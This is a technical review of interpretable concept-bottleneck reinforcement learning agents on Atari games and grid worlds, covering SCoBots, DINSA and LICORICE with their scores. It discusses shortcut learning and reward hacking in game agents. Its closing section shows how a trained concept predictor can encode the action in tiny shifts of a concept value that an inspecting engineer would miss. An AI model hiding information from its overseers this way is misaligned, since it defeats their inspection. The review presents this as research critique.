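They describe the first part as a reward for progress towards the flags. As printed, it rewards moving away from them, because the bracket is positive when the distance has grown. The appendix doesn't resolve the problem, since its formula, D(Player, Flag1).x + D(Player, Flag2).x, also uses plus signs. If the flags are at 60 and 92, a skier midway between them is 16 pixels from each, for a sum of 32, while a skier at 50 is 10 and 42 pixels away, for a sum of 52. The formula would therefore give a higher reward for missing the gate. If D is signed instead, as in the published trees, the sum keeps growing as the skier moves left. The printed Pong reward has the same fault, since it grows with the gap that it should penalise.

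The trained agents' behaviour suggests that the minus signs are missing from the text rather than from the experiments. With only the flag reward from the appendix, the skier learned to stop between two flags and stay there. This would be expected if the reward penalised distance, because the skier would then get the highest available reward for every step it stayed at the gate. Delfosse and colleagues fixed the problem this added reward had created by rewarding downhill speed as well. The change in distance in the main formula, with its sign corrected, would also help, because a skier who stands still gets nothing from it.

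The guided agent's human-normalised score is about 0.83, a little below the human level that Delfosse and colleagues claim. Its scores also varied a lot, averaging −6,530 points with a standard deviation of 3,326. Still, the unguided SCoBots and the image-based agents both did worse than random play. Their averages and standard deviations are identical, so both had probably settled into the same useless behaviour.

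**Kangaroo.** A mother kangaroo has to climb to the top floor, where monkeys hold her joey captive. Punching monkeys yields more total reward than climbing, so agents tend to stay on the bottom floor and punch instead of rescuing the joey as the designer intended. The published branch of the policy ends in a punch when a monkey is less than 7 pixels away.

The main text describes the added reward as based on the distance between mother and joey, but the code in the appendix never computes that distance. It checks which floor the kangaroo is on and rewards moving right on odd-numbered floors and left on even-numbered ones, counting from 0 at the top. Climbing 5 pixels earns as much as walking 1 pixel in the right direction. The reward is presumably designed this way because the route to the top zigzags, and a plain distance penalty could keep the kangaroo directly below the joey, far from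 the next ladder. The person who wrote this reward therefore did much more than choose weights for a list of concepts, since the reward supplies most of the route.

With this help, the guided agents completed the level in every evaluation and scored more points than the unguided SCoBots and the image-based agents, neither of which completed it.

The two repairs differ in whether they are meant to change which policy is best. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved in 1999 that adding a reward of the form γΦ(next state) − Φ(state), where Φ can be any function of the state, never changes the best policy. A reward for getting closer to a gate can take nearly this form, so it can speed up learning with little risk of changing the best policy. A reward of this form would not work for Kangaroo, because Delfosse and colleagues wanted to change the policy that is best under the game's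 own reward.

### The missing comparison with image-based agents

The Kangaroo and Skiing results show that the added rewards work, but not that a concept bottleneck is necessary. A reward function needs the object list only during training, so it could compute rewards from the game's memory while the policy worked from pixels. Delfosse and colleagues report no image-based agent trained with the added rewards, so the guided SCoBots differ from the image-based agents in both inputs and reward. They also differ from the unguided SCoBots in more than reward, because a person had pruned their concepts.

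Diagnosis also doesn't require a readable policy in Kangaroo and Skiing. Anyone who watches the kangaroo punch monkeys on the bottom floor can see the problem, and a Skiing score below random play is just as obvious a sign. The bottleneck does make the rewards convenient to write, since it already includes the distances and velocities.

*OCALM* (2024) used objects to define rewards without a person choosing the weights. A language model wrote the reward functions from descriptions of Atari games, using object lists from OCAtari. Agents trained on these rewards never received the true game score, but their scores still improved over training when the prompt had asked the model to consider relations between objects. Without that instruction, the model failed to produce a reward for Freeway that an agent could learn from. Relations can therefore be useful in the reward even if a neural policy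 can compute them.

Pruning more plausibly depends on the bottleneck, because an engineer can't open an image-based network and delete its use of one particular relation. The engineer could still remove a whole object without a bottleneck, by painting over the enemy in every training image or training the agent on No Enemy from the start. Delfosse and colleagues don't report that comparison either. The advantage hardest to reproduce without named concepts is being able to see that an agent relies on a relation and then remove only that relation.

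### Altered games across more agents

When the enemy was hidden, the agents may have failed because the input looked unfamiliar, regardless of what they had been tracking. Lazy Enemy is a fairer test because all the objects stay visible and only the enemy's behaviour changes. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, a 2025 preprint presented at two workshops, includes this variant in its tests of 12 types of agent on 17 games, with up to four changes per game. Every agent had trained only on the original games, and each result is the average of the middle half of 30 scores.

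Five of the six types of image-based agent failed on Lazy Enemy. PPO's score fell from 18 to −15, and DQN's from 19 to −15. The sixth, trained with IMPALA, an algorithm designed for training on many machines, went from 9 to 6. So the Pong shortcut is common but not inevitable. The image encoder probably doesn't explain the difference, because the PPO agents used the same style of encoder as IMPALA.

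The same pattern appeared in other games. When all the cars in Freeway stood still, four of the six agent types scored 0 or close to it, although the chicken only had to walk across. IMPALA was again the exception, with 35 points. In a version of Kangaroo without hazards, all six scored below 100, compared with 6,244 to 14,269 on the original. Some of that loss was unavoidable if there were no monkeys left to punch for points, but the route to the joey was safer, and agents that had learned to climb should have earned some points for climbing.

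Agents that work from object lists did better on some changes to the games and worse on others. The table compares PPO on images with two of these agents. One is an object-list network that receives the positions, sizes and categories of objects from two consecutive frames. The other, SCoBots, also receives relations between objects. Each cell gives the score on the original game, then on the altered one.

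| Game and change | PPO on images | Object-list network | SCoBots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout, player and ball turned red | 391 → 4 | 38 → 38 | 21 → 21 |
| Bowling, player shifted | 67 → 63 | 99 → 0 | 51 → 51 |
| Bank Heist, two police cars | 1,062 → 0 | 1,163 → 61 | 720 → 108 |
| Fishing Derby, fish on different sides | 41 → −98 | 18 → 3 | 23 → −4 |
| Amidar, enemies replaced by pigs | 1,052 → 1,313 | 357 → 25 | 116 → 18 |

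Changing colours did not affect the agents with object lists, as expected if their inputs leave out colour. In Breakout, though, their scores were already low and stayed low. Changes to positions or behaviour hurt these agents much more. In Boxing, the object-list network still scored 87 when the player turned red, but fell to −35 when the two boxers swapped sides. The colour change hurt the image-based agent more, lowering its score from 99 to −1, while the swap lowered it to 57.

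The clearest evidence that relations can help comes from Bowling, where shifting the player ruined the object-list network's performance but didn't affect SCoBots. But relations didn't help in Amidar, where both object-based agents lost most of their points and the image-based agent lost none. Perhaps the pigs appear in the object list under a different category. The study concludes that object-based inputs help mainly against visual changes and don't eliminate shortcuts when a game's dynamics change.

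These results weaken the contrast that Delfosse and colleagues drew on their 2024 HackAtari poster between deep agents, which struggle with slight changes, and adaptive "neurosymbolic" agents, which combine neural networks with explicit symbols. SCoBots are neurosymbolic, and they too can fail after a small change. A readable policy gives people a chance to find and remove shortcuts, but somebody has to do this for each one.

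### Can people read the trees?

The researchers who read the Pong tree had also built the agent, and there is little evidence on whether other people can read such policies. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (2025) cites user studies, mostly from outside reinforcement learning, that support the common belief that decision trees are easier to understand than neural networks. It also cites Zachary Lipton's objection that a compact network may be easier to interpret than a deep tree if "interpretable" means that a person can work through the model by hand. The study itself measures how much time and memory a policy needs to run, and doesn't use human readers. These measures make policies easy to compare, but they don't show whether the inputs have a meaning that a person understands.

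Tree size is another common substitute for testing readability with people. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) distils policies into trees, prunes branches and counts the remaining leaves. Some trees could be pruned up to a point without an immediate loss of reward. A smaller tree is probably easier to read, but according to the study, only controlled tests with people can establish how much pruning helps.

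Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) tested readable policies with human participants in *ReShap*. They distilled image-based agents into simple policies, including decision trees. In the first task, participants saw selected states from Atari games alongside one of these policies and had to work out which action the agent would take. In the second, they watched pairs of clips, one from the original agent and one from its readable copy, and rated their trust in each on a five-point scale.

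Predicting an action is a good test of whether someone can follow a tree, but unlike the SCoBots trees, these use 16 features computed by a neural network, none of which has a name such as "distance to the nearest ghost". A participant can compare feature 7 with a threshold and find the right action without learning anything about why the agent took it. Someone who follows the Pong tree would also learn that the enemy's paddle affects the move. To find out whether knowing this helps, researchers would have to give outsiders a tree with a known fault, such as this reliance on the enemy's paddle, and count how many notice it.

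## Finding the objects from pixels without labels

The published SCoBots trees refer to balls, paddles and flags, but the agents didn't have to find these objects because OCAtari read their positions from the game's memory. *Interpretable end-to-end Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning agents* (Nils Grandien, Quentin Delfosse and Kristian Kersting, October 2024) describes DINSA, a system that replaces these memory readings with a learned detector and plays from the screen image. DINSA keeps the relation extractor from SCoBots, but its final stage is a set of IF-THEN rules instead of a decision tree.

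"End-to-end" here means that the system covers the whole path from pixels to action. In machine learning the phrase often means that one training signal reaches every part, which isn't the case in DINSA. Grandien and colleagues first train the detector on recorded frames, then build a classifier on its output, train a policy on the resulting concepts, and extract rules from the policy. Reward never reaches the detector. If the agent loses points because the detector misses the ball, reward can change the policy but can't improve the detection. (Some other methods do let reward refine the coordinates.)

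### An autoencoder with a place for each object

The detector's network comes from *SPACE* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2020). It is an autoencoder, in which an encoder compresses the image into a small set of numbers and a decoder rebuilds the image from them. Training compares the rebuilt image with the original, so it needs no labels.

In an ordinary autoencoder the numbers in the middle have no fixed meaning. SPACE gives them roles. It divides the image into a grid, 16 by 16 in DINSA, and each cell can describe at most one nearby object, using four variables:

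- **Presence:** whether the cell describes an object at all.
- **Where:** the object's size and its position relative to the cell.
- **Depth:** which object is in front when two overlap.
- **What:** the object's appearance and outline, as a list of unlabelled numbers.

The decoder draws each object at its stated position, while a separate module paints the background. For each pixel, SPACE then mixes the two:

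image = α · foreground + (1 − α) · background

where α, between 0 and 1, is the share of the pixel that comes from the foreground. Once training is over, DINSA needs only the foreground encoder. It keeps the cells whose presence value is above a threshold, turns "where" into a box around the object, and passes "what" on to the classifier.

A good reconstruction doesn't guarantee good detection. The ball in Pong covers 8 of the frame's 33,600 pixels, so a copy of the image without the ball is still almost perfect. SPACE also has to start by assuming how large objects are. Lin and colleagues found that if the assumed size is too small, the model may split a large object into several boxes, and if it is too large, the model may miss small objects. This is a difficulty in Pong, where the paddle has eight times the area of the ball.

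### Motion in place of labels

*Boosting Object Representation Learning via Motion and Object Continuity* (Delfosse, Stammer and colleagues, 2022) tested SPACE on eight Atari games. SPACE's average F-score was only 38%, and it appeared to fail altogether on Pong. The F-score combines precision (the share of detections that are correct) with recall (the share of real objects detected), and is high only if both are high.

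MOC adds two losses to SPACE's own. The first, the motion loss L_M, uses the fact that objects tend to move. MOC takes the most common value of each pixel over many frames, which gives a picture of the background alone in a game with a fixed background. Any pixel that differs from this picture probably belongs to an object. MOC draws boxes around these pixels and uses the boxes as targets for the presence and position variables. L_M penalises the squared difference between the variables and their targets.

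The second loss uses the fact that objects rarely vanish from one frame to the next. It compares the appearance encoding of every object i with that of every object j in the following frame:

L_OC = Σ w · similarity(i, j)

The weight w is −5 if j is both the closest object to i and the most similar in appearance, since the two are then probably the same object. For all other pairs w is 1. Minimising the sum therefore pulls the encodings of one object together over time and pushes those of different objects apart. The full loss is

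L = L_SPACE + (1 − λ) · L_M + λ · λ_OC · L_OC

where λ_OC is a fixed weight and λ rises towards 1 as the detector's boxes come to agree with the motion data. Training thus concentrates on finding objects first and on describing them later. This order makes sense because the detector can't describe an object that it hasn't found.

With both losses, the average F-score rose from 38% to 85%. The encodings also made types of object easier to tell apart. Given one labelled example of each type, a simple classifier named 65% of objects correctly, 3.5 times as many as with SPACE alone. But the motion data depend on a still background. Alone, the background comparison had an F-score of 99% on Pong but 64% on Riverraid, where the scenery scrolls. It also can't detect objects that stand still.

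### Names, tracks and missing objects

DINSA still has to identify the type of object in each box, such as the ball. It uses k-means clustering, which sorts the appearance encodings into k groups and represents each group by its centre. A new object gets the type of the nearest centre. Grandien and colleagues set k to the number of relevant object types in the game. Because clustering doesn't name the groups, they took the names from a small sample of objects that OCAtari had labelled.

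Grandien and colleagues acknowledge that this step is not entirely unsupervised. In Pong and Boxing, they also use hand-written limits to discard boxes outside the playing area. They built the classifier on the best of five trained detectors, and had to compare detections with OCAtari's object lists to choose it. The detector was therefore trained without labels, but building the whole system did require some.

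Estimating an object's velocity requires identifying the same object in consecutive frames. A simple tracker matches each detection to the nearest object in the previous frame, starts a new track for any detection left over, and drops objects that have no match. It can confuse objects that cross paths, and the errors become serious if the objects overlap for several frames.

The relation extractor takes a fixed number of objects of each type. It numbers them by their distance from the player, discards any extras, and sets every concept that involves a missing object to zero. These zeros are ambiguous because a concept can also be zero when its objects are present. If the detector misses the ball in Pong, the distance between ball and paddle becomes (0, 0), the same value as when the ball is at the paddle. A neural network may learn that a group of zeros means "no ball", but a rule that tests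 only the vertical distance will treat the missing ball as level with the paddle.

### From a network to IF-THEN rules

Grandien and colleagues then use PPO to train a small network on the relational concepts, for 10 million frames instead of the 20 million used for SCoBots. They turn the network into rules with ECLAIRE, a two-step algorithm that Espinosa Zarlenga, Shams and Jamnik (2021) introduced in *Efficient Decompositional Rule Extraction for Deep Neural Networks*.

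1. For each hidden layer, ECLAIRE fits a decision tree that predicts the network's action from the outputs of that layer's units. Each path through the tree is a rule, such as "if unit 5 is above 0.3 and unit 12 is at most 1.1, move up".
2. Nobody can interpret "unit 5", so ECLAIRE checks in which recorded states the rule's condition holds and fits a second tree that predicts this from the network's inputs, here the relational concepts. The paths that end in "true" become rules about concepts, with the same action as before.

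Older algorithms translated each part of a condition separately and then combined the translations in every possible way. A condition with four parts and five translations of each would give 5⁴ = 625 rules. ECLAIRE translates the whole condition at once, which keeps the running time manageable for deep networks. It pools the rules from all layers and normally combines their predictions by voting. DINSA instead uses the matching rule with the highest confidence.

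Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues designed ECLAIRE for classifiers, so unlike VIPER, it doesn't collect states by letting the copy play. Grandien and colleagues recorded 50,000 states while the network played, with a random action a quarter of the time. The random actions add variety, but they may not produce the states that the rule set would reach through its own mistakes.

The rules are also hard to read, as Grandien and colleagues concede. There are many of them, their conditions are long, and rules for different actions can match the same state.

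### Pong survives detection, Boxing does not

The table shows average scores for agents whose networks had two hidden layers. "True objects" refers to OCAtari's object lists, and the pruned agents used the reduced concept sets from the SCoBots paper.

| Game and concepts | Network, true objects | Network, detected objects | Rules, true objects | Rules, detected objects | Image-based network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
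| Pong, pruned | 19.0 | 16.8 | 15.0 | 14.4 | 16.4 |
| Pong, all concepts | 17.4 | 16.8 | 4.8 | −7.6 | 16.4 |
| Boxing, all concepts | 93.0 | 65.0 | 91.2 | 51.8 | 90.3 |
| Boxing, pruned | 78.8 | 39.8 | 67.2 | 37.8 | 90.3 |

Each of DINSA's averages comes from five evaluation episodes played by an agent from a single training run. The image-based scores come from the SCoBots paper and are averages over three runs with twice as many training frames. The difference between 16.8 and 16.4 in Pong is therefore not meaningful, though it is fair to say that the network played about as well from detected objects as other agents did from images. The loss in Boxing is too large for a few unlucky episodes to explain.

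The rule set's score of 14.4 in Pong needs more caution. Grandien and colleagues tried four configurations, including two with a single hidden layer. With detected objects, the rule sets from the other three configurations all lost to the computer opponent, scoring between −7.6 and −3.2. The winning result shows that a readable policy can win at Pong from pixels, but it doesn't establish that the method reliably produces one.

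Training the policy on the detector's output probably helped. In the earlier MOC experiments, Delfosse, Stammer and colleagues trained agents on perfect object data and then switched them to detected objects. After the switch, the average score fell from 20 to −11 in Pong and from 36 to 8.4 in Boxing. The contrast resembles the one between independent and sequential training in Koh and colleagues' image classifiers. The earlier agents also used a different learning algorithm and different concepts, so the comparison with them isn't clean.

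The F-score poorly predicted in which game the agent would suffer. It was highest for Boxing and slightly lower for Pong, where the detector often missed the ball. A detection counts as correct if its centre is close enough to the object's true centre, but the accuracy an agent needs may differ between the two games. In Pong, a paddle 16 pixels high can return a ball that is several pixels from where the agent expects it. A punch in Boxing depends on the exact gap between the fighters, and a fighter's outline changes with every punch, which may shift the centre of the detected box.

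Tracking errors probably explain little of the loss in Boxing. The pruned agent used only current positions and distances, which don't depend on matching objects between frames, and its score still fell from 78.8 to 39.8.

### Trees mistaken for the skier

Grandien and colleagues also tested the detector on Skiing, where it found and correctly labelled only about four out of five objects. Its main fault was in classification, where it labelled many trees as the player.

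Skiing is harder than the other two games because it has more objects and because objects of one type can look different. K-means groups encodings by numerical closeness, without using object types, so trees that resemble the skier more than they resemble other trees can end up in the skier's group. A frame also contains one skier but usually several trees, so the trees have more influence on the positions of the cluster centres. Grandien and colleagues ran the clustering only once, from a random starting point, although k-means can give different results from different starts.

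Mislabeling the player does more damage than mislabeling a tree. Suppose the skier is at horizontal position 76, midway between flags at 60 and 92. The left flag is 16 pixels to the left, and the skier should go straight. If the system mistakes a tree at 20 for the skier, the same flag appears to be 40 pixels to the right. In the Skiing decision tree that Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues published, the branch for this case steers right when that distance is greater than 15. The mistake also changes the numbering of the other objects, which depends on their distance from the player.

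Grandien and colleagues left Skiing out of the later experiments because of its delayed reward, so no agent played it with this detector, and the effect of the mislabelled trees on a policy remains unmeasured.

### Why random noise did so little harm

The SCoBots paper suggested that imperfect detection would be a minor problem. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues dropped each object from OCAtari's lists with a probability of 5% and added normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 3 pixels to each coordinate. Agents trained on these noisy lists performed about as well as those trained on the original lists in every game except Kangaroo. The test covered only agents with a neural action selector, not the decision trees.

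Errors of this kind are small on average and independent of what is happening in the game. The error in the distance between two objects has a standard deviation of √(3² + 3²), or about 4.2 pixels, well within the height of a Pong paddle. If one bad reading sends the paddle the wrong way, the next will probably send it back. Missed objects also soon reappear. If each miss is independent, the chance of losing the ball for three frames in a row is 0.05³, or about 1 in 8,000. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues don't explain why Kangaroo is the exception, but an error of 4 pixels is large compared with the 7-pixel distance at which the agent throws a punch in that game.

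A trained detector makes the same mistake every time it processes the same image. If it can't separate the ball from the paddle when they are close, it will fail each time the ball reaches the paddle, which is when the agent most needs the information, and waiting for the next frame won't help. Some systematic errors are harmless. For example, if the detector always places the ball 5 pixels too low, the policy can learn thresholds that are 5 pixels off. Errors are damaging when they produce the same object list for two different situations, which no amount of policy training can fix, or when they make the lists differ in misleading ways.

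Randomness is only part of the explanation, because the agents in the SCoBots test had also trained with the noise. *Choose What to Manipulate* (2026) randomly deleted detected boxes while a robot performed two tasks, using a policy that hadn't been trained with missing boxes. The average performance score fell from 89.4% to 71.2% with 20% of the boxes missing and to 25.7% with 60% missing. Adding a mechanism that makes the policy less dependent on a new detection in every frame raised the score with 60% missing to 80.8%. For Atari agents, SCoBots and DINSA both suggest something similar, a Kalman filter, which combines each new detection with a prediction from the object's past motion.

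### Losses that grow from layer to layer

Grandien and colleagues name error accumulation as a possible drawback of a modular design. The relation layer alone can increase the error rate. If the detector gets four out of five objects right, as in Skiing, and its errors are independent, it gets both objects in a pair right only 64% of the time, so errors in 20% of objects would affect 36% of pairwise relations. It would get all five objects in a frame right about 33% of the time.

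In DINSA's Boxing results with all concepts, replacing the network with rules lowered the score by 1.8 points when the true objects were given. With detected objects, it lowered the score by 13.2 points, on top of the 28 already lost to detection. In Pong with all concepts, the drop from using rules similarly grew from 12.6 points with true objects to 24.4 with detected ones. The network may have learned complicated ways to compensate for bad detections that the rules don't reproduce.

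But the losses don't always compound. In the pruned agents, using rules lowered scores less with detected objects than with true ones in both games, perhaps because one bad detection affects fewer concepts. Agents with a single hidden layer show no clear pattern, and one of their Pong rule sets scored better on detected objects (−3.2) than on true ones (−15.8). Each agent was trained only once, so some of these differences must be due to chance.

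A chain of readable layers makes faults easier to locate. Grandien and colleagues could trace the problem in Skiing to a confusion between trees and the player before training any policy, whereas a poor score from an image-based network wouldn't have shown the cause. They could also replace the classifier and keep the detector. Another option is to remove a dependency between two stages, as in *SegDAC* (2025), a system for robot tasks. It outlines whatever lies in a detected box without using the box's label, so a wrong label can't spoil the outline.

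More recent Atari results come from a different kind of player. Baghel and Chopra (2026), in *See, Symbolize, Act*, had three general-purpose models that accept text and images choose the moves, without any training on the games. The models received the frame alone, the frame with a list of objects they had detected themselves, or the frame with OCAtari's list. In Space Invaders, with 20 to 50 objects on the screen, accurate lists helped all three, but their own lists helped only one:

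| Model | Frame alone | Frame and own list | Frame and true list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 80 | 150 | 175 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95 | 80 | 170 |
| GPT-4o | 130 | 65 | 185 |

Claude detected objects best, with an average F-score of 0.72 on deliberately difficult frames from three games, compared with 0.19 for Gemini and 0.12 for GPT-4o. Each game score averages only two runs, and newer models may do better. Still, GPT-4o did worse with a bad object list than with no list, even though it could see the frame and was free to ignore the list, which an agent with a strict bottleneck can't do.

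Newer Atari software makes it easier to skip detection. *JAXtari* (2026) describes re-implemented games that run on graphics processors and supply object lists directly, fast enough for training. An intermediate option is to give the detector a few human annotations, as *Object-Centric World Models from Few-Shot Annotations for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2025) does for agents that play Pong and Boxing.

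## Learning concepts from a small budget of labels

An agent can also learn its concepts from labelled examples, as Koh and colleagues' x-ray classifiers did. The network learns to predict a value such as the ball's height from the screen image, and a person or program supplies the correct value during training. This method needs no object detector and also works for facts such as whether a door is open, but it can require millions of labels.

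### One loss for concepts and reward

The simplest way to train such an agent is to take Koh and colleagues' joint loss and replace the error in the answer with a reinforcement learning loss:

L(θ) = L_RL(θ) + λ · L_C(θ)

Here θ is all the weights in the concept predictor g and the action selector f. L_RL is the loss of the reinforcement learning algorithm, which for PPO is the negative of the clipped objective. L_C is again the error in the concepts, usually the squared error for a quantity such as height. For a category, it is a loss that grows as the network gives the correct category a lower probability.

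The labels affect only g, because f comes after the concepts. Reward affects both, because the training signal passes back through f and the concept values into g. With a small λ, the value called "ball height" may drift from the ball's actual height whenever that improves play, while a large λ keeps it close to the label. A λ that works well in one game may not suit another, because the size of L_RL depends on the game's rewards and changes during training.

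The states that need labels also change as the agent improves. In DoorKey, a small grid world, the agent has to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. An untrained agent rarely sees the door open, while a trained agent sees it open in every game. Labels collected at the start therefore describe the wrong states. Joint training avoids this problem by labelling every state the agent visits, which is practical only when a simulator supplies the labels.

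### Teams that play through concepts

Concept bottlenecks were first used in reinforcement learning in games with several agents. In *Concept-based Understanding of Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior*, a 2022 workshop paper, Grupen, Omidshafiei and colleagues had each agent predict facts about itself, its teammates and its surroundings, then act on those predictions alone. They report that these policies performed as well as ordinary ones.

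Grupen's thesis, *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023), uses interventions mainly for diagnosis. It describes ten policies trained with λ = 0.1 on a game in which two agents cook and deliver soup. To find out whether the agents were cooperating, Grupen overwrote everything each agent predicted about its teammate. The reward collapsed for a team in which one agent fetched tomatoes and the other handled dishes, but it didn't fall for a team in which each agent worked alone on its own side of the kitchen.

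Overwriting one concept at a time showed that the cooperating agents relied almost entirely on which way the teammate was facing. Policies trained without that concept depended instead on whether the teammate was holding soup. These cues are narrow, like the enemy's paddle in Pong, and may fail with an unfamiliar partner.

In *Concept Learning for Interpretable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Zabounidis, Campbell and colleagues (2023) tested agents on a version of tag in which trained defenders keep scripted attackers away from a goal. The agents received positions, velocities and orientations instead of images. Their concepts included the attackers' strategy, which opponent to pursue, and the distance and angle to each opponent.

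One version of the policy acted on concepts alone. Another also had a residual channel, a set of unnamed numbers that passes extra information around the bottleneck to the action selector. The second version had no concepts for distance and angle, so the residual had to supply that information. The table shows the share of simulated games that the defenders won.

| Players per side | Ordinary network | Concepts only | Fewer concepts plus residual |
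|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.83 | 0.51 |
| 3 | 0.16 | 0.74 | 0.55 |
| 5 | 0.31 | 0.78 | 0.32 |

The residual made training unstable. With two or three players per side, some runs did nearly as well as the concepts-only policy and others did much worse. Still, the residual recovered some of the performance lost to the missing concepts. A policy with the same reduced set of concepts but no residual won only 23% of games with two players per side.

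The concepts-only policy may have outperformed the ordinary network because of its concept labels rather than its bottleneck. It was trained on labels for what the attackers were doing and whom to chase, whereas the ordinary network had to learn this from reward. Testing a network that predicted the same concepts as a side task, without having to base its actions on them, would separate the two effects. Zabounidis, Campbell and colleagues didn't test one.

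The policies also ran on four small robots, with 20 games for each condition. The concepts-only policy won 25% of its games without corrections and 95% when a program replaced its wrong concept values with correct ones. Corrections didn't help the policy with the residual, which won 10% without them and none with them. The distances and angles most needed correcting, but they passed through the residual, where they couldn't be corrected.

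### Spending the labels where the predictors disagree

All these agents had a label for every state. Ye and colleagues set out to reduce that number with LICORICE, which divides a fixed budget of labels among several rounds. Each round has four steps:

1. The current policy plays, and LICORICE keeps a random sample of the states as candidates for labelling.
2. Several separately trained concept predictors examine the candidates, and the annotator labels those on which they disagree most.
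3. The concept predictor g continues training on all the labels collected so far.
4. LICORICE freezes g and trains the action selector f with PPO. The improved policy then collects the candidates for the next round.

In Pong, the budget was 5,000 labelled states over five rounds, or 1,000 per round. LICORICE kept each state with a probability of 0.1 until it had 4,000 candidates, which takes about 40,000 steps of play. This spreads the candidates out in time. Consecutive frames are nearly identical, so labelling all of them would use most of the budget on near-duplicates. LICORICE then chose 200 states at a time and retrained five predictors from scratch before choosing the next 200.

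For a concept with categories, disagreement is the share of predictors that don't give the most common answer. If three of the five predictors place the ball at height 80 and the others at 81 and 95, the disagreement is 1 − 3/5 = 0.4. For a continuous concept, LICORICE uses the variance of the predictions. In both cases, it requests labels for the states where the predictors disagree most.

Because g is frozen while f learns, reward affects the concepts only by changing which states the agent visits and can have labelled. LICORICE therefore repeats staged training in rounds instead of training g and f jointly.

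In Boxing and Pong, f tended to keep behavior learned in the early rounds, when the concepts were still poor, so LICORICE retrains f from scratch in the last round of those games. It adds a penalty for choosing actions very different from the old policy's, which keeps the agent in states similar to the labeled ones.

### A few thousand labels instead of millions

Ye and colleagues tested LICORICE on five tasks with image input: PixelCartPole (cart-pole played from images), DynamicObstacles (a grid world with moving balls to avoid), DoorKey, Boxing and Pong. Each cell in the table gives the reward as a fraction of what PPO earned with the true concepts, followed by the concept error in brackets. The error is the mean squared error in PixelCartPole and the share of wrong values in the other tasks. In Boxing, a position within 5 pixels counts as correct.

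| Task | Labelled states | LICORICE | Labels at random times | LICORICE, labels from GPT-4o | Labels in joint training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PixelCartPole | 500 | 1.00 (0.02) | 0.34 (0.07) | 0.06 (0.25) | 4 million |
| DoorKey | 300 | 0.99 (0.05) | 0.89 (0.27) | 0.83 (0.31) | 4 million |
| DynamicObstacles | 300 | 0.99 (0.00) | 0.98 (0.02) | 0.88 (0.13) | 1 million |
| Boxing | 3,000 | 1.00 (0.05) | 0.96 (0.14) | 0.22 (0.98) | 15 million |
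| Pong | 5,000 | 1.00 (0.24) | 0.94 (0.60) | 0.13 (0.71) | 10 million |

Joint training achieved a reward between 0.97 and 1.00 on every task, with concept errors of at most 0.01. LICORICE matched that reward with a tiny fraction of the labels. Two other baselines used their whole label budget at the start of training. One labelled the first states encountered during training and achieved a reward of only 0.23 in PixelCartPole and 0.46 in DoorKey. The other chose early states by disagreement and achieved 0.36 and 0.76 on the same tasks.

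In the two Atari games, choosing carefully which states to label mattered less for reward. Labelling at random times was enough to earn at least 94% of the reference reward, and LICORICE's main advantage was in concept accuracy. Accurate concepts weren't necessary for a good score in Pong, where LICORICE earned 99% of the reference reward with only 1,000 labels, even though 65% of its concept values were wrong.

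Many of those errors may be small, because each Pong concept has dozens or hundreds of possible values and even an adjacent value counts as wrong. Some concepts, such as the rate at which the paddle's acceleration changes, probably matter little for returning the ball. But this agent scored highly even though about two thirds of its concept values were wrong, so a high score is no evidence that the concept layer can be trusted.

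The number of labels needed is also higher than the stated budgets. Each labelled state needs a value for every concept, so 5,000 states of Pong require 35,000 values. Ye and colleagues took these values from the simulators rather than from people, to imitate a perfect annotator. They chose the number of rounds for each budget by comparing final reward and concept error, and measuring concept error takes true labels that don't count towards the budget.

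Removing one component at a time showed that none was essential everywhere:

| Task | Full method | Single round | No random spacing | No selection by disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PixelCartPole | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.97 | 0.91 |
| DoorKey | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| DynamicObstacles | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.58 |
| Boxing | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.99 |

Repeated rounds matter in PixelCartPole, perhaps because an untrained agent soon drops the pole and never reaches the states where a good player spends its time. The 0.58 in DynamicObstacles has a standard deviation of 0.53 over five runs, so some runs must have failed while others succeeded. In Boxing, no component had much effect on reward, though using only one round raised the concept error from 0.05 to 0.14.

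### GPT-4o as the annotator

Ye and colleagues also replaced the perfect annotator with GPT-4o, a vision-language model from 2024. This worked moderately well in the two grid worlds and failed in the other three tasks. GPT-4o could estimate the cart's position and the pole's angle from four frames of cart-pole, but not their velocities. In Pong it got the ball's position wrong at least 98% of the time. It also made mistakes on yes/no questions, misjudging whether the door was open in 38% of the DoorKey states.

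Collecting more labels doesn't correct mistakes that the annotator makes repeatedly. In DoorKey, GPT-4o's labels had an error of 0.30, and the predictor trained on them had an error of 0.31. In Boxing, raising the budget from 1,000 to 3,000 labels didn't improve the concepts, and the reward fell from 0.34 to 0.22. Newer models may label far more accurately, but any mistake they repeat will still affect the agent.

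Researchers on image classifiers use such models more routinely, mostly for yes/no concepts. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes three ways to get the labels: comparing numerical representations of the image and the concept's name, running an object detector, or asking a model whether the concept is present. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026) reduces labeling by having a model label at most 1,000 images per concept and marking the rest as unknown. The same limit could reduce labeling for an agent, but agents often need coordinates, which are harder to get from a yes/no question.

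*CDE* (2025), a method for reinforcement learning agents, uses object outlines as concepts. It treats a vision-language model's output as noisy training data, so the policy doesn't act on that output directly.

### A ball height with a hidden message

A concept value can have low error and still carry information about something other than the concept. Suppose a jointly trained Pong agent has a single concept, the height of the ball, and the ball is at 116 in two different states. The paddle should move down in the first state, where it is above the ball, and up in the second, where it is below. The ball's true height doesn't distinguish these states, but g takes the whole screen as input, so it can output 116.01 for "down" and 116.02 for "up", and f can learn to choose the action from the last digit.

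The squared errors are 0.0001 and 0.0004, so the concept loss hardly changes while the reward rises sharply. An engineer inspecting the agent sees a correct ball height of 116, but g has in effect chosen the action and f only decodes it. A real network would probably use small shifts that are harder to recognise than a code in the last digit.

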